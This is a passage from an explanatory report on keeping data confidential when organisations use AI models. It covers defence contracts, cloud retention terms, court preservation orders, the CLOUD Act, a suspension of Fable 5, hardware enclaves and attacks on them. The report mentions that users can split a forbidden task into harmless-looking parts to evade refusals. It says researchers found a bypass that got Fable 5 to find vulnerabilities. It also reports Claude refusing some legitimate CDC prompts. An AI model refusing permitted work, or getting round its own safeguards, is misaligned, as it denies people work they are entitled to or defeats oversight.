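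Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This training is part of the model's weights, so it applies wherever the model runs and works without monitoring, but it is crude. A model that receives a list of phone numbers to analyse cannot tell whether a court approved the surveillance, and a user can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On a classified network, a similar fix could require waiting for a new model to pass its tests.

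The department said it feared trained refusals. A developer could reduce that fear by listing in the contract what the model will refuse, so the agency can test for those refusals before installation. This would not rule out hidden behaviour, but it would let the agency tell agreed limits from secret ones.

OpenAI's approach gives the developer the most control, which makes the department's choice look odd. The department excluded Anthropic, which could not access or change its model once it was installed, and signed with OpenAI, which runs live classifiers on every deployment. If the department had mainly worried about interference during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have troubled it more. The two companies' terms suggest that the department cared more about the words "all lawful purposes", which OpenAI accepted, than about who controlled the software. OpenAI told the government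 that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk.

Someone both sides trust, such as the agency's inspector general, could do the checking instead. The inspector general already has staff with clearances, who could examine a sample of prompts and tell the developer only whether the agency had kept to the terms. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk, which could help inspectors choose what to read. The developer would still depend on the government to report on itself, but it would have an inspector's finding as well as the agency's promise.

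### France's choice of a domestic developer

France's armed forces ministry has avoided some of these problems by choosing a French supplier. In January 2026 it announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, which is open to all the armed forces and to public bodies such as the atomic energy commission. The models run on French infrastructure. The ministry's stated reason was sovereignty, meaning French control of both its defence data and the technology that processes it.

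The export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthened the case for that choice. Ministries outside the United States that relied on an American closed model now had to consider that a decision in Washington could cut them off from new versions. With open weights, the French ministry could keep running and adapting a model even if its relations with Mistral broke down. However, Mistral does not release the weights of all its models, so this protection depends on which ones the ministry uses.

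France's approach also has drawbacks. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and French defence computing still relies on processors from the American company Nvidia. But an intelligence analyst may still find a somewhat weaker model on an accredited network far more useful than a stronger one that cannot be used with classified documents.

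## Private cloud and promises not to keep data

Few organisations can run a model on their own network, as a defence ministry does. A law firm or hospital that wants a strong closed model more often rents one through the cloud company that already stores its files. Salespeople tend to describe this arrangement, known as private cloud, as a model running inside the customer's own account, which is only roughly true.

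### How a private cloud works

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, runs models outside the customer's account, in a separate AWS account for each model developer. A law firm's software sends a document to the model's account and gets the answer back over Amazon's network. The firm controls this traffic from its own account through a network link, a choice of region, encryption keys, logs and a retention setting. Some of these controls stop people from reading the document, while others only record what Amazon has promised to do.

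The private network link is a technical barrier. With Amazon's version, requests never cross the public internet, according to Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the UK's environment department, so an eavesdropper outside Amazon has much less to intercept. But the link ends at Amazon's machines and doesn't stop Amazon from accessing the requests.

Regional processing depends on the provider's promise, because the customer picks a place but cannot see which machine does the work. With a standard deployment, Microsoft processes text in the geography the customer chose. With a "DataZone" deployment it may use any of its sites in the United States, or any in the EU, and with a "Global" one it may use any country where it runs the model. In all three cases it stores data only in the chosen geography. If a customer of Amazon's cloud lets requests move between regions, however, Amazon stores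 any text it retains in the region that processed the request, so a German firm's logs could end up in another country.

Customer-managed keys help protect stored data, such as a model a firm has trained on its own contracts. To run that model, Bedrock needs the customer's permission to use the key, which AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says includes decryption. Once the firm withdraws that permission, Amazon can no longer decrypt the stored copy. Until then, Bedrock can decrypt the files whenever it needs them, and on an ordinary machine the model has to work on readable text. The keys therefore help if a disk is stolen or after a contract ends, but they don't protect the data from an operator while the model is running.

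Amazon's access logs record each request with the user's identity, the time and the network address, so a firm can find out later which employee sent what, but they don't block access. The firm can also choose to log the prompts themselves, which creates another store of confidential text. These logs cover requests made through the service and would not show whether an engineer had read a machine's memory. AWS says no engineer can, because it built Mantle, the newer software that runs Bedrock's models, without "any technical means" for its operators to reach customer data. If the design works as Amazon describes, it is a real barrier, but customers have to trust Amazon that it does. Amazon also makes exceptions for abuse detection, which for some models include human review of flagged text.

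Zero data retention is also mostly a promise, though Bedrock lets a firm enforce part of it. If a firm sets its retention mode to "none", Bedrock refuses any request to a model that requires retention. The setting applies only in the region where it is made, and individual projects can override it. A firm can prevent both problems with an organisation-wide policy that forbids any other mode, but that policy only restricts the firm's own staff and doesn't verify that Amazon's machines write nothing to disk.

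### What zero retention leaves out

Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists the exceptions to its zero-retention arrangement in unusual detail. The arrangement covers the API and, under some conditions, Claude Code. It does not cover the Team and Enterprise chat applications, the Excel add-in, or the web console where programmers try out prompts. A firm can therefore have a valid zero-retention agreement while Anthropic stores every chat its lawyers have in the Team or Enterprise applications. The arrangement also does not automatically cover a new organisation the firm creates under the same account.

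Some features cannot work without storing something. The table gives the main ones and how long Anthropic keeps the data.

| Feature | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Batch processing of many requests | The jobs, for 29 days |
| Files uploaded for repeated use | The files, until someone deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |
| Running code on Anthropic's machines | Data in the code's working area, for up to 30 days |
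| Agents that Anthropic hosts | Transcripts, until the customer deletes them |
| Answers in a fixed format | Only the format's definition, for up to 24 hours after its last use |

Anthropic's system blocks most ineligible features for customers with a HIPAA account, but not for zero-retention customers. A programmer with a zero-retention account who sends 5,000 contracts through the batch service gets the results as usual, with no warning that copies will remain for a month. Even a format definition can reveal a client's name if a programmer has included it.

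Outside tools have their own rules for handling data, as they do under a hospital's agreement. When the model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may record the request. If a firm is working on a secret takeover, repeated requests for pages about one small manufacturer could reveal the target.

Zero retention also doesn't cover anything the law requires Anthropic to keep, or text that its safety systems flag. Those systems can flag innocent text. Anthropic sets some of its filters to trigger on requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

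If Amazon's filters detect an apparent image of child abuse, AWS may, in addition to the review mentioned earlier, block the request and report the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. US law requires providers to report this material once they know of it. A firm that defends people accused of offences involving such images, or represents the victims, should not send the image evidence to any hosted model.

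### The preservation order against OpenAI

In the copyright case described earlier, *The New York Times* and the other plaintiffs suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete their chats. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs and to store the preserved logs separately. OpenAI called the newspapers' theory speculation and asked her to reconsider. She refused within days, according to Duane Morris.

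Whether OpenAI had to keep a customer's data depended on the customer's product and retention agreement, regardless of how sensitive the text was. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the requirement covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. Enterprise and Edu customers and API customers with zero retention were exempt. A small law firm on the Team plan was paying for a business product, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats its lawyers deleted.

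OpenAI put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, expected paying API customers to consider providers whose retention policies the order did not affect, and thought this put OpenAI at a "massive competitive disadvantage". But another provider could have received a similar order in its own lawsuit, so the zero-retention exemption was better protection than changing providers.

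The parties then agreed to end the duty. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new logs from 26 September onwards. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the newspapers had named, wherever the requests came from.

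The newspapers wanted to read the logs as well as have them preserved. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The later order for 88 million logs, mentioned earlier, followed in March.

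The sampled conversations were consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order existed. OpenAI had them because it stores ordinary chats until users delete them. So for a client with confidential information, routine storage was at least as great a risk as the unusual order. As with the Swiss court's drafts, removing names may not hide who was involved.

### US orders and European clouds

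Storing data in Europe does not put it beyond the reach of American law. In 2013 US investigators demanded that Microsoft hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant did not apply there. Congress settled the question in 2018, before the Supreme Court ruled, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). Under the act, a cloud or communications provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if it stores the data abroad.

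US agencies still need a warrant, subpoena or other order that existing law allows. The act also lets a provider ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is neither American nor living in the US and obeying would risk breaking the law of a country that has a special agreement with the US. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed such agreements, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider may face contradictory duties, because under Article 48 of the GDPR a foreign court's order is not by itself an enforceable ground for sending personal data out of the EU.

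It is hard to say how often this affects European customers. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. A firm handling ordinary leases can reasonably accept that risk, but one defending a European bank against US prosecutors has a much more specific reason to worry.

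Zero retention helps here, as it did in the OpenAI case, but it doesn't protect completely because US wiretap and intelligence laws can compel some companies to capture communications in transit. Customer-managed keys help only if the provider cannot use them. If a firm lets Bedrock decrypt its files, Amazon also has a way to hand them over in readable form.

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which take two main forms. In the first, an American company builds a separate European service. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own German companies and staff who live in the EU. This keeps more data and administration in Europe and makes it harder for someone at headquarters to log in. But Amazon still owns the business, so if a US court decided that the parent company controlled the data, the court could order Amazon to hand it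 over. The European staff would then have to decide whether to cooperate.

In the second form, a European company runs the service on licensed American technology. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, does this with Google's software. No US parent runs the machines, so the CLOUD Act is a weaker threat, though it can still apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States. The service still depends on American updates.

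Neither form guarantees access to a particular model. Amazon warns that its services may differ in the sovereign region, so a firm should check that the model it wants is available there before moving its files. An American developer can also lose the right to supply foreigners, whoever owns the data centre.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both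 models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Amazon researchers found the bypass that alarmed the government and used it to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it complied and trained a new safety classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. By Anthropic's dates, the gap lasted nearly 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down to two weeks in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

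Customers who used Fable 5 through a private cloud from Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access to it, and they waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get it back. Their data was safe throughout, but a confidentiality contract does not guarantee that a model will stay available.

The model also behaved somewhat differently on its return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June could not assume the same test would give the same results in July.

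The episode is mild evidence of the danger of losing a service. The models were three days old, so few organisations can have depended on them, and anyone still using an older Claude model lost nothing. But Anthropic had only hours to act and could not warn its customers. A firm that lost its only model during a court trial would be much worse off. The order's terms could cause trouble even for firms whose service continued. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If a provider starts checking nationality, a future order might cut off half of a legal team and leave the rest working.

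### A contract checklist for a law firm

Suppose a Hamburg firm of 120 lawyers that handles mergers, employment disputes and some criminal defence wants to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Before signing, the firm should be able to answer eight questions.

1. *Which company will process the text?* On Bedrock it is Amazon. If the firm bought Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform instead, it would be Anthropic, although Microsoft doesn't share prompts to OpenAI's models there with OpenAI. Google offers both arrangements, as Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced in October. The firm should also ask its document-review supplier the same question, because that company may keep copies of its own.

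2. *Does the promise cover this model and these features?* Bedrock allows zero retention for Claude Opus 4.8, but normally not for Fable 5, whose developer requires retention for safety monitoring. The firm's programmers should list every feature their software uses and check each one. On Bedrock, one interface has a "store" option that looks like a privacy switch, but turning it off does not guarantee zero retention.

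3. *Who can change the settings?* The firm should set retention to "none" in every region it uses and lock that choice with an organisation-wide policy. Otherwise a programmer who wants to try a newer model could loosen the setting for a whole project.

4. *Where will the text go?* The firm should restrict processing to EU regions and check where Amazon would store anything it retained. If it also rents models from Microsoft, it should avoid the "Global" option.

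5. *What happens when a filter flags something?* The criminal lawyers will have descriptions of violence and perhaps photographs. The firm needs to know who would review a flagged document, how long the provider would keep it and whether anyone would tell the firm. Even customers whom Microsoft has excused from human review may have to accept it again, or face limits on their account, if its automated checks detect severe or repeated abuse.

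6. *Will the provider warn the firm about a legal order?* The contract should require notice whenever the law permits it, early enough for the firm to object in court. If Amazon refuses, as large cloud companies often do, the firm should decide which clients can accept the risk.

7. *Can the terms change?* When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. By October Amazon had stopped sharing them and did any required review itself. Customers had to opt in, so Amazon did not move anyone's data silently, but a firm that had told clients the developer never saw their documents would have needed to correct itself before using that model. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, treats such an update as a "compliance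 event" for lawyers. The firm should put the important terms in its signed contract, save dated copies of the web pages it relies on, and give one person the job of rereading them.

8. *What will the firm use if the model disappears?* It should test a second model from another developer on its own documents and keep its prompts and search indexes in a form that both can use. Since an American order could affect several developers at once, at least one fallback should be an open-weight model.

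If the answers are good, the firm could reasonably use Bedrock for most employment disputes and for mergers where the client has agreed to it. It should keep the criminal files off the service until it has settled the questions about flagged material. If a client is under investigation in the United States, a local model is the better choice, because investigators could send an order to Amazon without the firm hearing of it.

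## Hardware enclaves that hide data from the machine's operator

The Hamburg firm had reason to keep one client's files off Amazon's machines, because a US order could force Amazon to copy them. If the model ran in an enclave, Amazon should have no readable text to copy. The firm would then depend less on Amazon's promises and more on the hardware and the program running in the enclave.

### How a prompt passes through an enclave

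Suppose the firm wants a model running in a cloud company's enclave to summarise a witness statement. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out the main steps. Commercial systems differ in the details.

The protection begins when the machine starts up. Before the machine runs each piece of software, from the lowest-level start-up code to the program that loads the model, it computes a hash of that piece, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the value in a protected register. If the register holds *r* and the next piece of software has the fingerprint *m*, the new value is *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function. Software can update the register this way but cannot overwrite it with an arbitrary value, so an altered program leaves a different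 final value.

The enclave then creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key, which never leaves the enclave. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the final measurements and the public key. The firm's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurements match a program the firm has approved. Because the attestation includes the public key, the firm can encrypt the statement with that key and send it, knowing that only this enclave can read it.

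The model's weights are also encrypted. They sit on an ordinary disk, and a key management service holds the key. The enclave sends its attestation to the service, which releases the key only if the measurements are on its approved list. But anyone who can edit the list can bypass this check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model developer's administrator account at a cloud company, adds a rule and decrypts the weights without touching the hardware. Running the key service inside an enclave too would prevent this, but it is harder to build.

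The statement is still readable inside the processor, but the processor encrypts everything it writes to the separate memory chips and decrypts it when it reads the data back. It also turns off the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to pause the program and look inside it.

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. Nvidia's H100 and some newer GPUs have their own enclave features. With these features, the main processor encrypts the statement again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it into its private memory, where the KV cache also builds up. An operator can attach a GPU without these features to the processor's enclave, but the statement then crosses the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight".

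Finally, the enclave encrypts the summary so that only the firm's software can read it. An enclave does not prevent the traffic analysis that McDonald and Bar Or tested.

Buyers should ask where a service decrypts their prompts. Some services do this at the provider's front end, before passing the prompt to the enclave. That can hide the prompt from the model's developer but not from the company running the service, which could still truthfully advertise that its model runs in an enclave.

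### Whom the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the chip maker, which controls the system of keys used to sign attestations. Anyone who obtained a signing key could produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. Design mistakes can be just as damaging. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that defeated one of the protections in AMD's enclaves using software alone, and two attacks on Intel's enclaves in 2024. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors checked their own low-level code with a weak hash, so an attacker could load a malicious version. Chip makers can patch many such flaws, but customers benefit only if their software rejects unpatched machines.

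They also have to trust whoever wrote the approved program. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. A genuine chip will sign a genuine report even for a program that saves every prompt to a log. Someone has to read the source code and then confirm that the running program came from it. The cleanest way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file. An auditor can build the program independently and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. Without such a check, the company that compiles the program could add a hidden feature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about third-party code, such as the ready-made libraries that most programs include.

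Every update changes the measurements, so somebody has to repeat this work for each new version. A firm of 120 lawyers will not do it, so it has to rely on outside researchers, who can help only if the provider publishes enough for them to examine.

An enclave protects data much better against someone who logs in to the machine than against someone who opens its case, so it also matters who guards the hardware.

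### Three attacks on the memory chips

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot to intercept the data passing between them. SecurityWeek reports that the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

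| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | The protected memory of Intel's older enclaves, and attestation on AMD's |
| WireTap | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes | Attestation on Intel's older enclaves; the researchers extracted a signing key |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, similar equipment and control of the operating system's core | Attestation on Intel's and AMD's current enclaves, and on Nvidia GPUs that depend on them |

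TEE.fail exploited a choice that Intel and AMD made to keep memory encryption fast. According to SC Media, the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value in the same place always produces the same scrambled text. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values, and the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes.

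The researchers extracted signing keys from machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. They then ran work on an Nvidia GPU outside the enclave while still passing Nvidia's attestation. Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's enclave, so breaking the processor's attestation also undermined the GPU's.

An attacker can extract a key from one server and use it to sign reports for another that has no protection, without tampering with the machine a customer is using. The WireTap team demonstrated this on blockchain networks that rely on enclaves. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the team joined one network's test version with a forged report and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. To do the same to a law firm, the attacker would also have to divert the firm's prompts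 to the unprotected machine, which a dishonest operator could do easily but a stranger could not.

Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but neither plans a fix, because they regard physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to resist. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre where the threat is an intruder on the network. It is much less satisfactory for a customer who bought an enclave for protection from the operator, since the operator decides who enters the building. The WireTap paper advises networks not to accept machines from just anyone. A business should likewise ask its provider who runs the data centre and how the service recognises its own machines.

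An enclave would protect the Hamburg firm's data much better than an ordinary hosted model. Neither an engineer with administrator rights nor a hacker who had stolen the engineer's password could read the witness statement. If the approved program stored nothing, investigators would later have no log to demand. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that nobody could obtain users' queries by subpoena. That is probably right about past queries, but a government could try to make the operator tamper with a machine, or make the program's author approve a version that copies prompts. Either would be much harder than copying a log, but the client under investigation may still prefer a model in the firm's own office.

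### What outsiders can check

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its system. Since 2024 its Private Cloud Compute has handled AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, at first only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish every program the servers run, and to give researchers tools for studying them and access to live servers in a special research mode. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the underlying machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer.

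Two of Apple's measures make an attack like TEE.fail harder. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and it can add entries but not remove them. A key stolen from a server outside the service should therefore be of little use. For components that could leak users' data, Apple also requires attestation based on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker with a stolen Intel key would still need to defeat the other vendor's check. These measures give less protection if someone with access to the data centre tampers with a machine already on the ledger.

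Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. Publishing the programs lets researchers notice a harmful change, but perhaps only after Apple has released it. The protections on Google's machines were also incomplete at the start, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer of 2026. Apple (2026) published an audit report with the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the controls for the system that provisions the service's machines. The report covers the year to April 2026, before the service expanded to Google's data centres.

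Outsiders can inspect less of Google's own service, Private AI Compute. It runs features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The general processors use AMD's enclaves, but the language models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google describes the TPU platform's security as "comparable to a typical TEE" (the technical term for an enclave), a weaker claim than saying it is one. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open system of this kind, criticises Google's service as hard to verify because its code is closed and Google does not publish the finished programs.

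The main independent evidence is a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, which received access from Google that the public does not have. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review (NCC Group, 2025). They examined the overall design and the TPU platform, and read the source code of the server that receives requests. They did not examine the AMD-based platform, so the review provides little evidence about the part most exposed to attacks like TEE.fail.

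The consultants found a flaw in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Under some conditions, someone could identify a user from the timing of the traffic. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The review was paid for but still published an unwelcome finding, which is some evidence of its independence, though nobody outside can repeat the review.

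A business that rents enclave machines and supplies its own program can check much more. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that Google Cloud customers could use H100 GPUs in Confidential Space, its service for running approved programs in enclaves. Machines with a newer Nvidia GPU were available in preview. Google also published open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's computer and decrypts it only in the enclave.

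Customers of Google's Confidential Space can have Intel check the attestation instead of Google. If Google ran both the machine and the checking service, a customer worried about Google would gain little from the check. Intel is a better choice where it made the processor, because the customer already has to trust Intel.

Anthropic has published a paper describing a design, but no system that outsiders can test. The paper lists what a trustworthy service would need, including source code that the customer can audit. *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level design without an implementation that others could deploy. Customers can use the paper to prepare questions for vendors, but it is not evidence that Claude runs this way.

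### Which models a business can use in an enclave

In early December 2026, none of the strongest closed models was generally available to businesses as a hosted service in an enclave. OpenAI came closest with Private Inference, which it introduced on 29 September and began testing with a small group of customers on 25 November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI says that its staff cannot read prompts or answers during processing and that customers can verify this protection. It is still adding the hardware it needs for a wider release.

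The service is an alpha, or early test version, and OpenAI has not announced a price. Faisal reports that it has no general release date either, though businesses can register their interest. The Hamburg firm could reasonably apply but should not plan a case around getting in. If accepted, the firm should ask whether it can see the source code, whether an independent auditor can rebuild the program, and whether its own software will check the attestation before sending each document.

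Anthropic and Google have no equivalent product that the firm could use. The scheme Anthropic announced for businesses in September encrypts stored data with the customer's own keys, but it does not hide a prompt while the model processes it. Google's Private AI Compute is for phone features. The LessWrong essay estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave services by mid-2027.

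Businesses that can accept a less capable closed model can also buy Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the Canadian developer Cohere. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the model runs in an Intel or AMD enclave, and Intel's service checks the attestation before the customer sends any data.

Open-weight models are the easiest to use this way, since any company with suitable machines can load them into an enclave. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Turning a 50,000-token bundle of witness statements into a 1,000-token summary would cost the firm about 11 cents. But Phala passes requests to other companies that run the enclaves, so before sending anything, the firm would need to know which company would process the statements, in which country and on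 which chips.

### How much an enclave slows a model down

Enclaves slow a model only slightly if most of its running time goes to calculations inside the GPU. The extra work comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the GPU and the main processor. A small model finishes each token quickly, so this work takes up a larger share of its time.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the slowdown in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) by running open-weight models on a single H100 with the enclave features on and off, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the features on, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights produced about 7% fewer tokens per second, and the version with 70 billion weights ran at almost the same speed. Longer prompts and answers also reduced the relative slowdown, because the model did more calculating for each data transfer.

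A lawyer waiting for a summary would not notice a 7% slowdown. But several of the researchers worked for Phala, which sells enclave services, and the H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip. Google promises "minimal performance impact" on its newer enclave machines, but its announcement includes no measurements.

The larger uncertainty is about models too big for one GPU. The strongest models run across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and an enclave service has to protect those connections too. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of those connections. A near-zero slowdown on one GPU therefore does not show how much a frontier model would slow down. A buyer should ask for a test with the same model, number of GPUs and document length that it plans to use.

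Besides reducing speed, enclaves may be limited by hardware supply. OpenAI's need to add hardware before a wider release suggests that suitable machines are scarce, and a provider cannot necessarily turn every existing GPU into an enclave.

### Hiding the weights from the customer

An enclave can protect the developer as well as the customer. A developer could send an encrypted closed model to a customer's own building without letting the customer copy it, because the key service releases the key to the weights only to an approved program. The customer would check that the program did not leak prompts, and the developer would check that it did not leak weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation. The customer's administrators cannot use the encrypted model until the enclave passes the checks.

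When the machine is in the customer's building, the developer has to worry that the customer might tamper with it, whereas in a cloud the customer has that worry about the operator. The customer can also work on the machine in private for as long as it likes. TEE.fail is therefore a more serious threat to weights in a stranger's server room than to prompts in a well-guarded data centre. Researchers have also extracted weights without opening a machine. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered weights by observing encrypted memory.

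For models with dangerous abilities, the research organisation RAND recommends enclaves that resist physical attacks, with keys that never leave them and code that auditors have approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a developer of such models may want to hide the weights from its own staff, from the first stage of training. Someone who stole one employee's password then couldn't get a readable copy of the weights.

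A provider can also put a safety classifier in the enclave to read the prompt and send out only a verdict. Under a related scheme, OpenAI plans to receive just the category and severity of suspected misuse. If there were ten categories and three severity levels, an alert could take only 30 values, too few to reveal a document's text. A wrong category could still embarrass a customer. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved problems. Customers may want time to inspect each new classifier, but the provider may need to install it the same day to stop an attack.

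### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip maker or the people guarding the hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt. If *E* encrypts, *D* decrypts and *f* is the model, the computer turns the encrypted input *E*(*x*) into a result *y* for which *D*(*y*) = *f*(*x*). The computer never decrypts the input, so a thief who copied its entire memory could not read the customer's data.

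Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for large models. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text. One pass over 128 tokens took about 10 minutes on a single GPU. BERT-base has about 110 million weights, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion. Even if the method were a hundred times faster, BERT-base would need about six seconds to analyse a paragraph, and a chatbot needs another pass for every token it writes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not ready for this work.

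A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Customers could use it to confirm that they got the model they paid for, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says it slows a model by several orders of magnitude. A business that needs a capable model and cannot let the operator read its prompts must therefore either trust an enclave's hardware or run the model on its own machines.

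## Closed models installed on the customer's own machines

The Hamburg firm cannot yet count on getting any of the strongest closed models as a service hosted in an enclave, but it could ask a vendor to install one in the firm's office. Vendors use phrases such as "on-premises", "self-hosted" and "inside your security perimeter" for quite different products, and several of these products still send prompts to the developer.

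### Which part runs locally?

The firm should ask every vendor where the model's weights are, because the text must be sent to whichever machine runs them. If the firm wants an agent to search a client's files for every payment to a certain consultant, a vendor could keep the files, the agent's tools or the model itself in the office, and call any of these arrangements local.

If the files are local but the model runs elsewhere, the vendor supplies a data connector through which the model fetches pages, and every page it fetches leaves the office.

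If the tools are local too, the firm's own machine searches the folders and opens the spreadsheets. But the model uses the result of each step to choose the next, so the machine has to send those results to the model. A search for the consultant's name might send out only a few lines, but they would be the lines an investigator most wanted to see.

Prompts stay on the firm's own machines only if the model's weights are installed there too. Even then, the software may send usage counts or fault reports to the vendor, so the firm also needs a list of every outgoing connection and the data it carries.

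The clinic's test of unplugging the network cable is harder to interpret with a closed model. If the model keeps answering, its weights must be on site, though the software could still send stored logs once someone reconnects the cable. If the model stops, its weights may be elsewhere, or the software may only have lost contact with a licence server.

### Products that leave the model elsewhere

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Dell to bring Codex, its agent for programming and other office work, to "hybrid and on-premises enterprise environments". The firmest commitment was a data connector between Codex and Dell's AI Data Platform, which many companies use to store data on their own premises. The companies would also "explore" links with Dell's hardware for running AI. OpenAI did not state where the model would run, so a buyer should assume that prompts leave its premises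 until OpenAI confirms otherwise in writing.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, include a licence for software that customers install on their own systems. The licence covers code, containers, data and "other works". Model weights could count as data, but OpenAI never mentions them, so it is unclear whether the licence covers them. Customers may use the software only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, which sounds more like a licence for connecting programs than for a complete model.

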